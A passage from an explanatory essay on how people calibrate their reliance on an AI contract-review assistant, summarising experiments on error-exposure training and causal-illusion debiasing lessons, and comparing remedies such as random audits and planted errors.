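After the training, people were no better at estimating the AI's accuracy, and they made more mistakes, apparently because they ignored more good advice. Their reliance on the AI fell more if they saw its wrong verdicts first. That group switched to the AI's verdict 29% of the time, down from 39%. However, the changes in reliance didn't differ reliably across all four groups, including the control group, so some of the decline could be due to tiredness. The study took people 51 minutes on average. The experiment is good evidence that the training didn't help, but much weaker evidence that it did harm.

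The training probably failed for two reasons. Participants across the experiment already underestimated the AI, thinking it got about 5.8 of ten reviews right when it got 8, so showing them more of its errors could hardly correct them. The training also misrepresented the AI, because the researchers set its accuracy at 50% for the eight training reviews. They wanted to encourage a critical attitude without revealing how good it was. But if a lawyer started with an accurate estimate of 80% and updated it by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.1, eight such cases would lower the estimate to about 63% on average. Anyone who trains people on selected failures should tell them how often those failures occur in real work.

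### Teaching people to look for comparison cases

Training against causal illusions has a better record, though none of that training involved AI. It addresses the lawyer's other question, whether the assistant makes her letters any better.

In *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, researchers strapped a small piece of ferrite to each student's wrist and falsely told them that it improved mental and physical performance. The students then did mazes and physical exercises that seemed to confirm the claim. Afterwards, the researchers explained why this evidence was flawed. The students had done the mazes only with the ferrite, so there was no comparison. They had done the exercises first without it, so they were already warmed up and practised when they used it. The session took about 80 minutes.

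Afterwards the students played doctor with two made-up drugs, and the researchers compared them with students who hadn't yet had the session.

| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of the useless drug (0 is correct) | 62 | 31 |
| Rating of the drug that worked | 70 | 72 |
| Share of patients given the useless drug | 75% | 56% |

The training halved the illusion without making students doubt a drug that worked. The debugging exercise failed to do the same for the AI. But only 60 students took part in the training, all at a technology summer camp. *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs* also reports the objection that the lesson and the test were too similar to show that students could apply the idea elsewhere.

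Martínez, Matute and colleagues (2024) addressed much of this in *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, running a version with a metal ring for 1,668 students in 40 Spanish schools. About 90% of those who tried the ring thought it worked at least a little. The lesson again reduced the illusion, by an estimated 0.48 standard deviations. Trained students gave the useless drug to 53% of patients, versus 66% for the others.

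Six months later, the researchers tested 257 trained students and 96 untrained ones from the same schools on a new story, about injections that might make evil aliens harmless. About half of the original effect remained, which is respectable for a single lesson. The trained students still used the injection a little less, on 60% of aliens compared with 66%. The lesson therefore carried over to a new subject, but the alien task had the same structure as the drug task. The lesson may not carry over to a law office, where nobody presents the cases one by one and asks for a rating.

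Much shorter lessons have smaller effects. In *Instruction on the Scientific Method Provides (Some) Protection Against Illusions of Causality*, Chow, Goldwater and colleagues (2024) gave some participants one page explaining why a clinical trial leaves some patients untreated. Others read the page, then judged three examples of drug companies' claims and received feedback. In the first two experiments, participants chose which patients to treat, and instruction lowered their ratings of a useless drug by about 7 points on a scale from −100 to +100. Instructed participants also treated fewer patients, which could entirely explain the lower ratings. In a third experiment, the researchers fixed which patients received the drug, and instruction had no clear overall effect.

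In the fourth experiment, participants saw the results as totals on one screen. The single page lowered ratings by about 8 points and the page with examples by about 11, and the number of patients people had treated made no difference. A page of advice seems to help people read a summary, but it does little to change an impression formed case by case. The lawyer would probably get more from the advice if she could see the table of aided and unaided letters. Without the table, she would benefit mainly from writing more letters alone. Even that probably wouldn't correct her judgment completely, since people in every group still overrated the useless drug when most patients recovered.

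### Durability, transfer, cost and underuse

| Remedy | How long it lasts | What it carries over to | Main cost | Danger of underuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Until the assistant or the work changes | Only the kinds of task in the sample | About 15 minutes per contract | Low, because the auditor counts successes too |
| Planted errors | As long as people don't recognise the plants | Mostly errors that resemble the plants | Making, tracking and removing them | Some, because people may expect too many errors |
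| Practice on failures | Through sessions lasting hours; longer effects are unclear | Unclear | A few staged failures | High if failures are commoner in training than in real work |
| Lessons on comparison cases | About half the effect left after six months | A new story in the same kind of task | 80 to 90 minutes, once | Low in the experiments |

The remedies address different mistakes, so one can't replace another just because it takes less time. A lesson on comparison cases takes an hour and a half, but it won't reveal that the assistant misses faults in leases. An audit could reveal that, but not whether her letters are better with the assistant.

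Before choosing, the firm should find out whether the lawyer trusts the assistant too much or too little by comparing the number of faults she expects in 100 unflagged contracts with the audit's estimate of about 9. If she expects 1, staged failures may help her. If she expects 30, they would probably make her judgment worse, and she would learn more from reading the sound contracts that the assistant was right not to flag.
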